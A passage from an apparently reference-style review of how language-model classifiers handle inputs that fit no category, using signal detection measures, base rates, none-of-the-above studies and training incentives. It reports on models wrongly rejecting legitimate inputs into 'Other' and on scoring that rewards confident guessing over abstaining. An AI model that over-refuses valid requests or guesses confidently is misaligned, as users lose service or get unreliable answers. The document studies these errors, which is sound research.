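A separate question can also be about something other than the categories, such as whether the user meant to address the assistant. In *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures*, Schneider, Mercier and colleagues (2026) put this question to three small, recent models, with and without examples. They used 3,030 German utterances that a smartwatch assistant had failed to understand, about 71% of which were not meant for it, such as background conversation or television. Going by their accuracy figures, Gemma 4 E4B filtered out 89% of the unintended speech without examples and 92% with them. Adding examples lowered the share from 93% to 89% for GPT-4.1 nano and from 51% to 22% for Qwen 3.5 4B.

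Yet with examples, Qwen ranked the utterances slightly better, even though it accepted nearly all of them. Schneider and colleagues also computed the model's probability for each answer, and the chance that a random intended utterance scored higher than a random unintended one rose from 90% to 93%. A different cut-off on the model's probability would have recovered most of the loss, but a user who sees only the yes or no answer cannot change the cut-off.

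### The number of categories

All these prompts become harder as the list of categories grows. The clearest early evidence is in *Beyond the Known* (2024). Wang, He and colleagues tested the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 with 5 to 40 listed categories and messages from 20 unlisted ones. They told the model to answer "unknown" if no category fitted. The table shows the detection rate for each number of examples per category.

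| Listed categories | No examples | 1 example | 3 examples | 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72.6 | 88.5 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| 10 | 51.7 | 76.8 | 72.8 | 79.5 |
| 20 | 48.5 | 62.4 | 71.1 | 65.8 |
| 30 | 30.6 | 54.4 | 52.6 | 47.6 |
| 40 | 31.9 | 45.6 | 40.9 | 32.8 |

Giving one example per category improved detection of out-of-scope messages for every number of categories tested. With 40 categories, adding more examples erased that gain, although accuracy on in-scope messages kept rising, from 67% with no examples to 87% with five. A conventionally trained classifier still detected 77% of out-of-scope messages with 40 categories.

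Wang and colleagues think that too many in-scope examples act as noise when the model judges out-of-scope messages. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, found a more specific mechanism that might contribute: small models without instruction training treat the examples' labels as the complete list of possible answers. When Liu labelled the examples with nonsense words such as "foo" and "vex", four models gave those words 42% to 67% of the probability and the correct answer less than 0.2%. Wang and colleagues' examples all carried listed categories and never "unknown", so each added example may have made the model less likely to answer "unknown". But Liu didn't test a "none" label, and the effect was weaker in one instruction-trained model when the prompt used its normal chat format. The mechanism also wouldn't explain GPT-4o's fall on BANKING77, where the prompt did include "fallback" answers.

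GPT-4o handles long lists much better, though not perfectly. Sali and Toraman hid a quarter of the categories, used their messages as a fixed out-of-scope test, and listed a third, two thirds or all of the remaining categories. On CLINC150, going from 37 to 112 categories lowered detection from 87.4% to 78.7% with names only and from 91.0% to 78.1% with ten examples. With the balanced check, detection fell only from 97.9% to 94.9%. On the insurance data, going from 17 to 51 categories lowered detection from 87.9% to 63.7% for the prompt with examples, but detection with the contrastive check rose slightly, from 90.2% to 93.4%.

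A longer list contains more categories that resemble the out-of-scope message, and some of them may even be acceptable answers. Another of Sali and Toraman's tests suggests that this resemblance matters more than length. They cut the list to the five categories most similar to each message. Detection fell on all six datasets, by up to 8 points, when the prompt gave only category names, but rose on all six, by up to 12 points, when it also gave ten examples per category. They treat this result as an observation that needs more study.

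Arora and colleagues tested the effects of the number of categories and their breadth separately. They wrote sample queries for 20 narrow kinds of shopping request, such as asking for laptops under a certain price or asking whether a laptop has enough memory. They then merged up to five of these into one broader category and listed between one and five categories at a time. For a model that gives only an answer, their score is the average of the detection rate and the share of in-scope messages accepted, so a model cannot raise it by rejecting everything. Adding categories or broadening them lowered the score for both Claude and Mistral models. Breadth hardly affected in-scope accuracy, so a test on in-scope messages alone would have missed the harm. They recommend narrow categories and short lists, but when a system must cover a fixed range of requests, narrower categories make the list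 longer.

The length of the list may matter less with later models. Given written descriptions of categories covering all of CLINC150, Löwe and Silcock's classifier rejected 891 of the dataset's 1,000 natural out-of-scope queries (89%) and 96 of its 4,500 in-scope ones (2%). In some of its remaining errors, the classifier assigned a query to a neighbouring category whose description did not cover it.

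### Letting the model name what is missing

Kim, Lee and Hwang (2025), in *Reflexive Guidance*, had the model produce categories outside the list for each input, since nobody knows in advance which inputs will fit no listed category. They tested the method on images, with 200 listed categories and the none label "none of these classes".

In the first stage, the model sees the image without the list of categories and names 20 classes that are visually similar to it and 20 that are dissimilar. For an aeroplane, the similar classes might include "airliner" and "rocket", and the dissimilar ones "bicycle" and "piano". In the second stage, the model receives a single list of the 200 categories, the 40 suggestions and the none label, and gives a prediction and a confidence score for every class. If it picks a suggestion or the none label, the image counts as out-of-scope. One model had classified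 a picture of a doughnut as "bagel", a listed category, but chose "chocolate dipped donut" when the suggestions were available.

| Model | Out-of-scope rejected, none label only | Out-of-scope rejected, with suggestions | In-scope accuracy, none label only | In-scope accuracy, with suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-26B | 26.9 | 89.1 | 91.2 | 93.5 |
| InternVL2-76B | 55.5 | 91.1 | 89.1 | 90.9 |
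| GPT-4o | 83.9 | 96.0 | 90.6 | 91.6 |

The gain for InternVL2-26B is the largest from any prompt change described so far, and accuracy on in-scope images also rose. The figures exclude replies in the wrong format, which made up between 3% and 39% of the total. The two conditions therefore don't cover exactly the same images, but that difference can't account for a rise from 27% to 89%.

The suggestions have to come from the input itself, because a fixed list of outside classes, like a fixed set of outside examples, covers only what its author thought of. With suggestions based on each image, InternVL2-26B's chance of ranking a random in-scope image above a random out-of-scope one rose from 63% to 93%. When Kim and colleagues instead had GPT-4o suggest outside classes from the 200 category names alone, the chance rose only to 66%.

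The method handles some in-scope inputs worse, which the accuracy figures don't show. If a user sets the confidence threshold so that the system accepts 95% of in-scope images, the suggestions raise the share of out-of-scope images it wrongly accepts from 19% to 26% with GPT-4o and from 44% to 64% with InternVL2-76B. At a threshold that accepts 90% of in-scope images, the suggestions lower that share from 16% to 4% with GPT-4o and from 44% to 9% with InternVL2-76B. Kim and colleagues trace the problem to a small group of in-scope images with doubtful labels, for which the stronger models suggest a class that fits the picture better than the official one. They don't count this as a fault of the method, but these are still false rejections for a user who needs the images filed under the official categories.

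Text would probably make this problem worse, because a model can easily suggest a listed category in other words. If a bank's list has "card_arrival" and the model suggests "card delivery tracking", an in-scope message could be assigned to the suggestion instead. A prompt could reduce the risk by showing the list first and asking only for categories that are not on it. *Coarse-to-Fine Open-Set Graph Node Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) does something similar for texts linked in a network. Its prompt lists the classes, asks whether the text belongs to any of them, and tells the model to answer "outside" only when highly confident. The model then names the listed class if the text fits one, or makes up its own if not. A further prompt asks for possible near out-of-scope categories, which are unlisted classes in the same major subject areas.

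## Willingness to reject and ability to tell inputs apart

Suppose a bank rewrites its prompt, and its message sorter now rejects 80% of out-of-scope messages, up from 60%. The sorter may have become better at recognising them, or it may just answer "none" more often to all messages. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how an observer decides whether a signal is present, separates these possibilities by also using the false rejection rate, which is the share of in-scope messages that the sorter wrongly rejects.

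The theory treats the model as if it gave every input a score for how badly the listed categories fit, and rejected the input when the score passed a threshold. The scores of in-scope inputs form one bell curve. Those of out-of-scope inputs form another of the same width, centred on a higher score. *Discrimination*, the ability to tell the two kinds of input apart, is the distance between the centres in standard deviations:

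d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the detection rate, F is the false rejection rate, and z is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A model that rejects both kinds of input at the same rate has a d′ of 0, whatever that rate is. If the threshold is midway between the curves, a model with a d′ of 1 handles 69% of each kind correctly, and one with a d′ of 3 handles 93% correctly.

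Willingness to reject depends on where the threshold lies. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the usual formula for the criterion c, the threshold's distance from the midpoint:

c = −½ · (z(H) + z(F))

When the decision is whether to reject, a positive c means that the model is reluctant to do so.

If the bank's old prompt falsely rejected 5% of in-scope messages, its d′ was 1.9. If the new prompt falsely rejects 14.5% of them, d′ is still 1.9 and the sorter has only become more willing to reject. If it still falsely rejects 5%, d′ has risen to 2.5 and the sorter has become better at telling in-scope messages from out-of-scope ones.

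Two models can be similarly accurate but need opposite corrections. Dong and colleagues compare gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini on When2Call, a test in which a model should call a tool in some cases and not in others. Averaged over the two kinds of case, Gemma's accuracy is 65% and Phi's is 64%. But Gemma rarely calls the tool, even when it should, while Phi calls it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't.

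The formula also changes how some earlier results should be interpreted. When Sali and Toraman gave GPT-4o ten examples per category on BANKING77, its detection rate fell from 66% to 55%, but its estimated false rejection rate fell from 18% to 4%. Its d′ rose from about 1.3 to 1.8, so the examples helped it tell inputs apart while making it less willing to reject. Their sceptical prompt raised both rates on CLINC150 and left d′ at about 3.6. Grote and colleagues' separate question about outliers raised detection but lowered precision, which suggests a similar shift in willingness to reject, but they don't give the rates needed to check.

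The RVL-CDIP test of category definitions also lacks false rejection rates. If gpt-oss-20b's false rejection rate rose from 5% with category names only to 14% with the dictionary definitions, that would mean the model had not become better at telling inputs apart.

### Warning the model about wrong answers

Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?*, tested how warnings affect whether models decline to answer. Their test, Abstain-QA, has 2,900 multiple-choice questions, each with the option "I Don't Know/None of the above". Half the questions are unanswerable because the team replaced the correct option with a plausible wrong one. 1,000 are exam questions from MMLU, and another 1,000 are Pop-QA questions about simple facts, such as a person's occupation. The other 900 are about the ragas, or melodic scales, of Carnatic music, a classical tradition of southern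 India that the models knew much less about.

In the plain condition, the prompt offers the option without encouraging the model to use it. The first warning says that wrong answers could do extreme harm, and tells the model to choose the option if it even slightly suspects that it doesn't know the answer, or if it thinks the answer is missing. A second, more severe warning adds that the user will go to prison if the model makes mistakes.

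The paper gives the detection rate H and the abstention rate A, which is the share of all questions on which the model chose the option. Since half the questions are unanswerable, A is the average of H and F, so

F = 2A − H

With the plain option, GPT-4 Turbo had an H of 32.8% and an A of 20.3% on the Carnatic questions, which makes F 7.8%. Madhusudhan and colleagues did not calculate d′, so the values of F, d′ and c here were calculated for this reference from their results.

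| Prompt, GPT-4 Turbo on Carnatic questions | Detection rate | False rejection rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain option | 32.8% | 7.8% | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| First warning | 50.8% | 17.2% | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| Severe warning | 62.2% | 30.8% | 0.81 | 0.10 |

The first warning raised detection by 18 points without changing d′, so GPT-4 Turbo rejected questions more readily but was no better at telling unanswerable questions from answerable ones. The severe warning raised detection by another 11 points, while d′ fell slightly. With 450 questions of each kind, each d′ has a standard error of about 0.1, so the fall may be due to chance.

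Some of the "false" rejections are reasonable, because the option also means "I don't know". With the plain option, GPT-4 Turbo answered 48.0% of the answerable Carnatic questions correctly, rejected 7.8% and got 44.2% wrong. With the severe warning, it answered 38.4% correctly, rejected 30.8% and got 30.8% wrong. On net, 13 of the 23 extra percentage points of rejection replaced wrong answers and 10 replaced correct ones. A bank might prefer the severe warning if rejections cost it much less than errors. But d′ counts all 23 points against the model, so it understates how sensibly the model used the option.

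The next table shows whether other models behave the same way. Each cell gives d′ with the plain option, the first warning and the severe warning, in that order. The table omits GPT-3.5 Turbo because, with the plain option, it rejected none of the answerable questions on two of the three sets, so its d′ is not finite there.

| Model | Carnatic music | Exam questions | Simple facts |
|---|---|---|---|
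| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.97, 0.97, 0.81 | 1.33, 1.56, 1.54 | 2.37, 3.14, 3.11 |
| GPT-4 32K | 1.17, 0.98, 0.95 | 1.36, 1.35, 1.37 | 2.46, 2.74, 2.88 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.57, 0.62, 0.55 | 0.73, 1.09, 1.12 | 1.84, 2.49, 2.42 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.96, 0.58, 0.62 | 0.60, 0.87, 0.64 | 1.65, 1.91, 1.73 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.41, 0.26, 0.28 | 0.44, 0.39, 0.24 | 1.37, 1.84, 1.94 |

On the Carnatic questions, neither warning clearly improved any model's discrimination. After GPT-4 Turbo, the clearest example is Mixtral 8x22B. The first warning raised its detection rate from 27% to 65% and its false rejection rate from 12% to 41%, so d′ hardly changed. Willingness to reject changed most for Mistral 7B on the exam questions. The first warning raised its detection rate from 19% to 71%, but also raised the share of answerable questions it rejected from 9% to 57%.

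On the simple facts, by contrast, d′ rose for all five models. GPT-4 Turbo's detection rate rose from 84% to 98%, while its false rejection rate went only from 8% to 13%. A change of threshold alone could explain these figures only if the bell curve for answerable questions were almost four times as wide as the other, which seems unlikely. The first warning probably helped because it states that the answer might be missing, which the plain prompt doesn't. A model that can name a composer can use that hint to check whether the name is among the options. On the Carnatic questions the models often couldn't produce the answer, so they had nothing to check for in the options.

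Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that strict warnings and step-by-step reasoning can significantly improve abstention. This is fair for the simple facts, where asking GPT-4 Turbo to reason step by step, with the plain option, raised d′ from 2.37 to 3.07. On the Carnatic questions, the same request doubled its detection rate to 67% but raised its false rejection rate from 8% to 40%, and d′ fell to 0.70. Five worked examples raised GPT-4 Turbo's detection rate on the exam questions from 26% to 34%, but d′ stayed at about 1.3.

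All six models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may respond differently to threats of prison. The calculation needs only the two rates, so anyone can repeat it on a current model.

### Willingness differs between models

In their main experiment, Dong and colleagues measured discrimination and willingness separately for 44 open models. Instead of classifying inputs, the models judged whether using a tool was wise in a given situation, such as using a humidifier in a very dry room. A fixed rule calculated how much the tool would help, so the boundary between yes and no was the same for every model.

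Discrimination mostly rose with size within a model family. Willingness depended more on the particular model. For example, two releases of Mistral-Small-24B are the same size, but one used tools too rarely and the other too often. If willingness to answer "none" varies in the same way, a bank that switches to a new release of its model could get many more or many fewer rejections from the same prompt.

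Dong and colleagues also changed willingness without changing the prompt, by adding a fixed pattern to a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. This raised the share of When2Call cases in which Mistral-24B called the tool from 37% to 55%, but lowered accuracy by 3 points. They then made the shift permanent by training models to imitate their own altered versions, with no significant change in discrimination. Training on the correct answers improved discrimination but also moved the threshold.

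Some apparent reluctance to act is only a preference for one answer word. The team found this by reversing the question, for example by asking whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "no" meant acting. For three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B, a preference for "No" explained most of the reluctance. The other twelve models in this test were reluctant even without that preference. A none label might have a similar problem if a model tends to avoid or favour the word "none". Asking a reversed question ("does this message fit any category?") would be an easy way to check.

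*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) looks for the threshold inside the model. It defines an internal score, read at the end of the input. The score's sign matched the model's choice to answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases. The score separated answerable from unanswerable inputs well above chance, but on average 27% of unanswerable inputs still fell on the "answer" side, from 11% for a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to 41% for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model.

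Moving the threshold would make the model reject more of the inputs that fit no category, but also more of the answerable ones. The 27% miss rate does not by itself show that the threshold is badly placed, because a model with a d′ of 1.2 and a threshold exactly midway would miss just as many.

Willingness to reject can also be expressed as a level of confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) fits a curve to find the confidence at which a model is equally likely to answer and to abstain. All its questions had answers, so this level measures how cautious a model is, not whether it can recognise a question without an answer.

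When a study must give a single number, it can require success on both kinds of input, as the dual accuracy of Miyai and colleagues does. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) paired 263 tasks that an AI agent should carry out with slightly altered versions that it should decline or ask about. Of the 17 models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, handling both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs. Thirteen models scored below 50%. These tasks are much longer than sorting a message, but the results show that recent models still have trouble deciding whether to act. A low score on pairs doesn't show whether a model acts too readily or refuses too readily, so the separate rates still matter.

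### When out-of-scope inputs are rare

A classifier that tells inputs apart well can still be wrong in most of its rejections if few inputs are out of scope. On CLINC150, Löwe and Silcock's GPT-5-mini classifier rejected 891 of the 1,000 out-of-scope queries and 96 of the 4,500 in-scope ones, which gives a d′ of about 3.3. Of its 987 rejections, 90% were correct, but at the same rates most would be wrong if fewer than 2% of queries were out of scope.

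That 90% depends on the test's mix of queries, of which 18% are out of scope. If π is the share of inputs that are out of scope, then

rejection precision = π · H / (π · H + (1 − π) · F)

Suppose only 100 of a bank's 10,000 messages, or 1%, are out of scope. The classifier rejects 89 of them and about 211 of the other 9,900. Only 89 of its roughly 300 rejections, or 30%, are then correct, although the classifier has not changed.

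| Share of inputs out of scope | Rejections that are correct |
|---|---|
| 18% (the CLINC150 test) | 90% |
| 10% | 82% |
| 5% | 69% |
| 1% | 30% |
| 0.1% | 4% |

If fewer than about 2.3% of messages are out of scope, most rejections are mistakes. A bank might accept this if it pays someone to read the rejected messages, because that person reads 300 messages instead of 10,000. But if it instead replies "we can't help with that", it would turn away more than two customers it could have served for each correct refusal.

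A less willing classifier with the same d′ would do better here. If a wrong acceptance and a false rejection are equally bad, the best threshold lies above the midpoint by

ln((1 − π) / π) / d′

standard deviations. At π = 1%, that threshold would catch about 59 of the 100 out-of-scope messages and falsely reject only about 12 of the others. The classifier would make 53 mistakes in total, compared with 222 at its actual threshold. These figures rely on the far ends of the bell curves, where real scores may not follow the theory, so they are only a rough guide. Still, the right willingness clearly depends on how common out-of-scope inputs are, and an ordinary prompt doesn't tell the model that.

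The false rejection rate can also change outside the test. CLINC150's test set has the same number of queries in every category, while a bank may get hundreds of questions about blocked accounts for every one about exchange rates. Löwe and Silcock's classifier falsely rejected "how can i unfreeze my bank account", for example. The description of the nearest category covered only customers asking why their account was blocked. If customers often asked this, that one narrow description would produce a large share of all false rejections.

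Under Löwe and Silcock's rule, a poor fit alone doesn't justify the none label. This should make the model less willing to reject inputs, which suits a setting where out-of-scope inputs are rare. Löwe and Silcock didn't compare the rule with another wording, so its effect on the two rates is unknown.

Their results also show that a detection rate can fall sharply for reasons unrelated to willingness or discrimination. In another run, the system, which draws up its own categories, created ones for general knowledge and household advice, and it put 711 of the 1,000 out-of-scope queries in listed categories. Its detection rate was only 29% by CLINC150's official labels. But many of those queries were no longer out of scope, since a trivia question belongs under "general knowledge" if the list has that category.

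### Too many inputs in "other"

A prompt can also push a model to reject inputs whose category is unclear, not just inputs that fit none. *MultiSoc-4D* (Pramanik, Antu and colleagues, 2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok to sort Bengali social media posts into seven topics, such as sports and economy, or "Other". The guidelines define "Other" as the label for posts that fit none of the topics, but also make it the default for posts that are highly ambiguous or lack context.

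People labelled 500 of the same posts under the same guidelines. They put 291 in "Other" and gave the remaining 209 a topic. The paper gives only the number of posts that each model put under each label, so the exact detection and false rejection rates are unknown, but the totals put bounds on them. ChatGPT put 427 posts in "Other", and at most 291 of these belonged there, so it wrongly rejected at least 136 of the 209 posts that had a topic.

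| Labelled by | Posts in "Other" | Posts with a topic wrongly in "Other", at least | False rejection rate, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 291 | – | – |
| Grok | 441 | 150 | 72% |
| ChatGPT | 427 | 136 | 65% |
| Gemini | 390 | 99 | 47% |
| Claude | 169 | 0 | 0% |

These minimum rates are already far above most of the false rejection rates in other tests, but they don't show how well the models told the posts apart. ChatGPT's total would fit a model that put every post belonging in "Other" there and falsely rejected 65% of the rest, or one that put 85% of both kinds there and so had a d′ of zero.

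Claude, by contrast, put 122 fewer posts in "Other" than people did, so its detection rate was at most 58%. Many of the missing posts seem to have gone to "National", which Claude used 191 times and people used 96 times. The four models averaged 357 posts in "Other", only 23% more than the human count, because Claude's underuse partly offset the severe overuse by the other three.

Pramanik and colleagues blame the instructions for what they call "label collapse" and describe it as common to all four models, but Claude's count doesn't fit that description. The default rule is a plausible cause, though people working under the same rule used "Other" much less than the three other models did. Perhaps more of the Bengali posts were unclear to those models, so the rule applied more often. Testing this would require the same prompt without the default rule, which the study didn't include. The study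 also doesn't name the model versions. Across the full dataset of 58,000 posts, where each model labelled a quarter, "Other" made up only 51.8% of the labels, less than the human share in the sample of 500, so the overuse may be less severe across the whole dataset.

In the sample, though, a researcher who used these models to count posts about technology would get far too few. People found 20, ChatGPT and Grok found 2 each, and Gemini found 4. One published example, a report that customers of the online shop Evaly could not get refunds, is under "Other", although "Economy" was on the list.

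Using several models doesn't necessarily reveal the problem. On the posts that all four models labelled, they agreed unanimously on "Other" more often than on any topic, and never on economy, education, entertainment or international news. Their agreement partly reflected a shared tendency to use the fallback label. Pramanik and colleagues suggest that future work add a separate label for uncertain cases, which would distinguish posts labelled as unclear from those labelled as belonging to no topic.

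## Why models pick a listed category when none fits

Three of the four models overused "Other" on the Bengali posts, but in most other tests models gave a listed category to inputs that fitted none. Researchers have looked for the cause of this error in how models compare options, what training rewards, which internal signals lead a model to answer, and how model size and reasoning affect the error. Nearly all their experiments used question answering, where "none" can mean that the right answer is missing from the options, that the question has no answer, or that the model doesn't know the answer. The first case is the most similar to a message that fits no category, so evidence about the other two is weaker when applied to classification.

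### Comparing the options with each other

A model can find the best label on a list without checking whether that label is any good. Suppose it scores how well each label suits the input. The highest score identifies the best label, but to reject the input the model must also check whether that score is too low. Adding a none label doesn't add this check. For example, the input "My report card was lost help!" shares two words with the label "lost_or_stolen_card" and no words with "none of the above", so the none label will probably score lower if the model scores it like any other label.

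In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of failure in question answering. They used MMLU, a collection of 14,042 multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. They made two versions of each suitable question, one with "None of the above" in place of the correct option and one with it in place of a wrong option. They tested 28 models, all from early 2025 or before, and had them reason step by step before answering. The table shows accuracy in percent for eight models and the average for all 28.

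| Model | Original question | "None of the above" is correct | "None of the above" is a wrong option |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.8 | 65.7 | 85.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93.4 | 59.2 | 86.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 93.1 | 53.1 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.2 | 48.7 | 82.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.4 | 46.1 | 82.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84.2 | 41.2 | 76.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.5 | 31.6 | 71.8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 80.2 | 20.6 | 76.0 |
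| Average of all 28 | 73.8 | 35.0 | 67.4 |

Tam and colleagues describe a consistent 30% to 50% drop in accuracy when "None of the above" was correct. Measured in percentage points, the drop was in that range for 20 of the 28 models, but DeepSeek-V3 lost only 25 points and Claude 3 Haiku lost 60. When "None of the above" was a wrong option, accuracy fell by 6 points on average, so its presence alone did not hurt accuracy much. The better models were also somewhat selective in choosing it. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, chose it for 59% of the questions where it was correct and at most 14% of those where it was wrong.

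In one example, a model chose an option it could have ruled out. Tam and colleagues asked GPT-4o which of four molecules are steroids: testosterone, triglycerides, progesterone and DNA. It correctly chose testosterone and progesterone when that pair was an option. When "None of the above" replaced the pair, GPT-4o chose the option listing testosterone, progesterone and DNA. But when they asked about DNA separately, it correctly answered that DNA is not a steroid.

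If models mostly compare options, they should do better on questions they can answer before looking at the options. A model that has calculated 42 can search the list for 42 and find that it is missing. The results by subject partly support this. The smallest drops were 18.0% in college mathematics and 20.3% in high-school mathematics, and the largest was 66.3% in business ethics. (The paper's abstract gives different figures, 14.6% for mathematical reasoning and 48.1% for business ethics, without explaining the difference.) But the drops in elementary mathematics (31.3%) and abstract algebra (33.7%) were about as large as those in physics and chemistry. The drop was only 28.0% in global facts, where the model recalls an answer instead of calculating it, so having a definite answer seems to help whether it is calculated or recalled.

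Flawed questions could produce the same pattern. In business ethics, a second option may be defensible once the best one is removed, as with the overlapping categories in BANKING77. Tam and colleagues tried to exclude such questions. For example, they dropped one whose answer was "a fetus" because "an embryo" remained among the options. But GPT-4o did most of the screening, and it agreed with people on only 72.4% of a 200-question sample. They also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 for that sample, which can't be right, because kappa corrects for chance and so can't exceed raw agreement.

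Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 questions from MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, and replaced each correct answer with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked every question and confirmed that this was now the right answer for only 68 of them, which suggests that an unchecked test could contain many flawed items.

On those 68 questions, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93% to 84%, o3-mini from 96% to 79%, and Llama 3.3 70B from 81% to 43%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost between 26 and 37 points, though the paper's text and table differ on which model lost how much. Bedi and colleagues take the drop as a sign that models match familiar patterns instead of reasoning. But a model could also reason correctly and still tend to avoid "none". They didn't test "none" as a wrong option, so their results can't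 separate these explanations.

People find "none" difficult too. Tam and colleagues cite an experiment by DiBattista and colleagues in which students' average exam score fell from 61% to 42% when "none of the above" was the correct answer. They also cite research on eyewitnesses, who tend to pick someone from a line-up even when they should pick nobody. The students' 19-point drop is about half the models' average drop, but the questions differed, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether people or models are better at rejecting wrong options.

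The wording of the none option also affects how often models choose it, which shouldn't happen if a model checks every option and finds them all wrong. Tam and colleagues tried four phrases with the same meaning. When the phrase was the correct answer, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model chose "None of the above" 32.3% of the time but "Answer not found" only 13.4%. GPT-4o-mini's rates for these two phrases were 47.6% and 37.6%. For all three models in this comparison, the best wording was either "None of the above" or a full sentence saying that no option was correct. A bank could easily test different wordings of its own none label.

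For classification, the best evidence comes from an experiment by Sali and Toraman. Llama 3.1 70B often failed to reject out-of-scope messages when it chose from a list, but it rejected most of them when it checked one proposed category at a time. The two prompts also differed in other ways. Models' tendency to rely on a label's usual meaning could make wrong choices more likely, and a longer list contains more labels that look plausible.

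### Training that rewards guessing

Another explanation is that models learn to guess because tests reward it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make this argument about "I don't know" answers in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with any chance of being correct scores better on average than abstaining. If developers choose and train models to do well on such tests, the models will tend to guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined used this kind of right-or-wrong grading. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit for "I don't know", but possibly less than for a flawed answer.

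They also argue that the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, produces errors even if the training text contains none. They prove that a model's rate of false statements is roughly at least twice its error rate at classifying statements as valid or invalid. Arbitrary facts such as birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn, so if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model at this stage should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This half of the argument has little bearing on sorting inputs into categories, because a model doesn't need rare facts to recognize that a question about sport doesn't belong in a list of banking requests.

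The argument about test scores also needs adjusting, because right-or-wrong grading gives "none" full credit when a test offers that label and nothing else fits. But few tests contain such questions. Tam and colleagues found a "none of the above" option in only 352 of MMLU's 14,042 questions, so it was the right answer in at most 2.5% of them. In an ordinary classification dataset, every input has a category, so a rejection is always wrong. A model trained towards high scores on such material would learn to avoid "none" even though no grading rule discourages it. This is an inference from the make-up of the tests, and Kalai and colleagues didn't measure it.

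Training experiments confirm that rewards can change how often a model abstains. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave Qwen3-8B full reward for a correct answer or an expression of uncertainty, and nothing for a wrong answer. The model had rarely abstained before this training, but afterwards it abstained on 55.2% of PopQA's simple factual questions and 27.5% of GPQA's graduate-level science questions. Always abstaining would also have earned full reward, so these figures alone don't show that the model became better at recognising which questions it couldn't answer.

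Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on its own good and bad answers to exam questions, including versions where "None of the above" was correct and versions where it was wrong. They compared this model with a copy trained only on ordinary questions.

| Test | "None of the above" | Ordinary training | Training with "none" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | correct | 28.5 | 57.7 |
| MMLU | a wrong option | 64.1 | 54.7 |
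| GPQA | correct | 18.2 | 38.9 |
| GPQA | a wrong option | 39.0 | 30.0 |

Accuracy doubled where "none" was correct and fell by 9 points where it was wrong, so the model probably became more willing to choose "none" in general. It may also have become better at recognizing when "none" is correct, since the gain was more than twice the loss on both tests. This is uncertain because accuracy doesn't separate false rejections from other errors. The model was trained on MMLU questions but also improved on GPQA, so the change carried over to questions from another source. Models' reluctance to choose "none" therefore comes at least partly from training, as the relation-extraction models that overused "None" also suggest.

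*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument, tested whether models change how often they abstain when the prompt states the scoring rule. The test gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the 4,326 factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark. The prompt said that abstaining would earn either nothing or half, three quarters or nine tenths of the credit for a correct answer. The two highest levels are equivalent to deducting 3 and 9 points for an error when a correct answer earns 1 and abstaining earns 0. All four models abstained more as the credit rose, but not enough, and at those two levels each would have scored better by never answering.

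These results are about uncertain facts, but they are relevant to prompts that sort messages. A bank that stated how much harm a wrong label does might get more rejections, though perhaps fewer than that harm would justify. Kalai and colleagues also show how accuracy scores can favour the less reliable model. OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy on SimpleQA than GPT-5-mini because it answers almost every question, although more than three quarters of its answers are wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains.

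*Paper close reading*, a commentary on the abstract and introduction of the 2025 paper, argues that if pursuing benchmark scores causes models to make things up, it is unclear why the leading models do so less as their scores rise. The commentator asked newer models for Kalai's birthday, an example from the paper. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 said they didn't know. DeepSeek's default model invented a date three times in a row, but stopped once the prompt gave it the option to say it didn't know.

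The objection counts against a strong form of the argument, in which better scores must mean more guessing. It is less of a problem for the 2026 paper's claim that developers have ways to reduce false answers but accuracy scores discourage their use. In the SimpleQA experiment, for instance, each model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. This reduced errors, but also lowered accuracy when the prompt stated no scoring rule.

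Another possible cause, according to the commentary, is that the people or programs grading answers during training sometimes reward a plausible falsehood because they don't recognise it as false. Graders could make the same mistake in classification by accepting a neighbouring label that looks reasonable, although the commentary doesn't discuss that case.

### A default "can't answer" response

In 2025, Anthropic researchers who study how models work internally reported that the model Claude has a default "can't answer" response, which it suppresses when a name in the question seems familiar. This works well when the model knows the fact in question, but it can recognise a name without knowing that fact. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* cites work that traces some invented answers to misfires in the parts of a model that recognise names.

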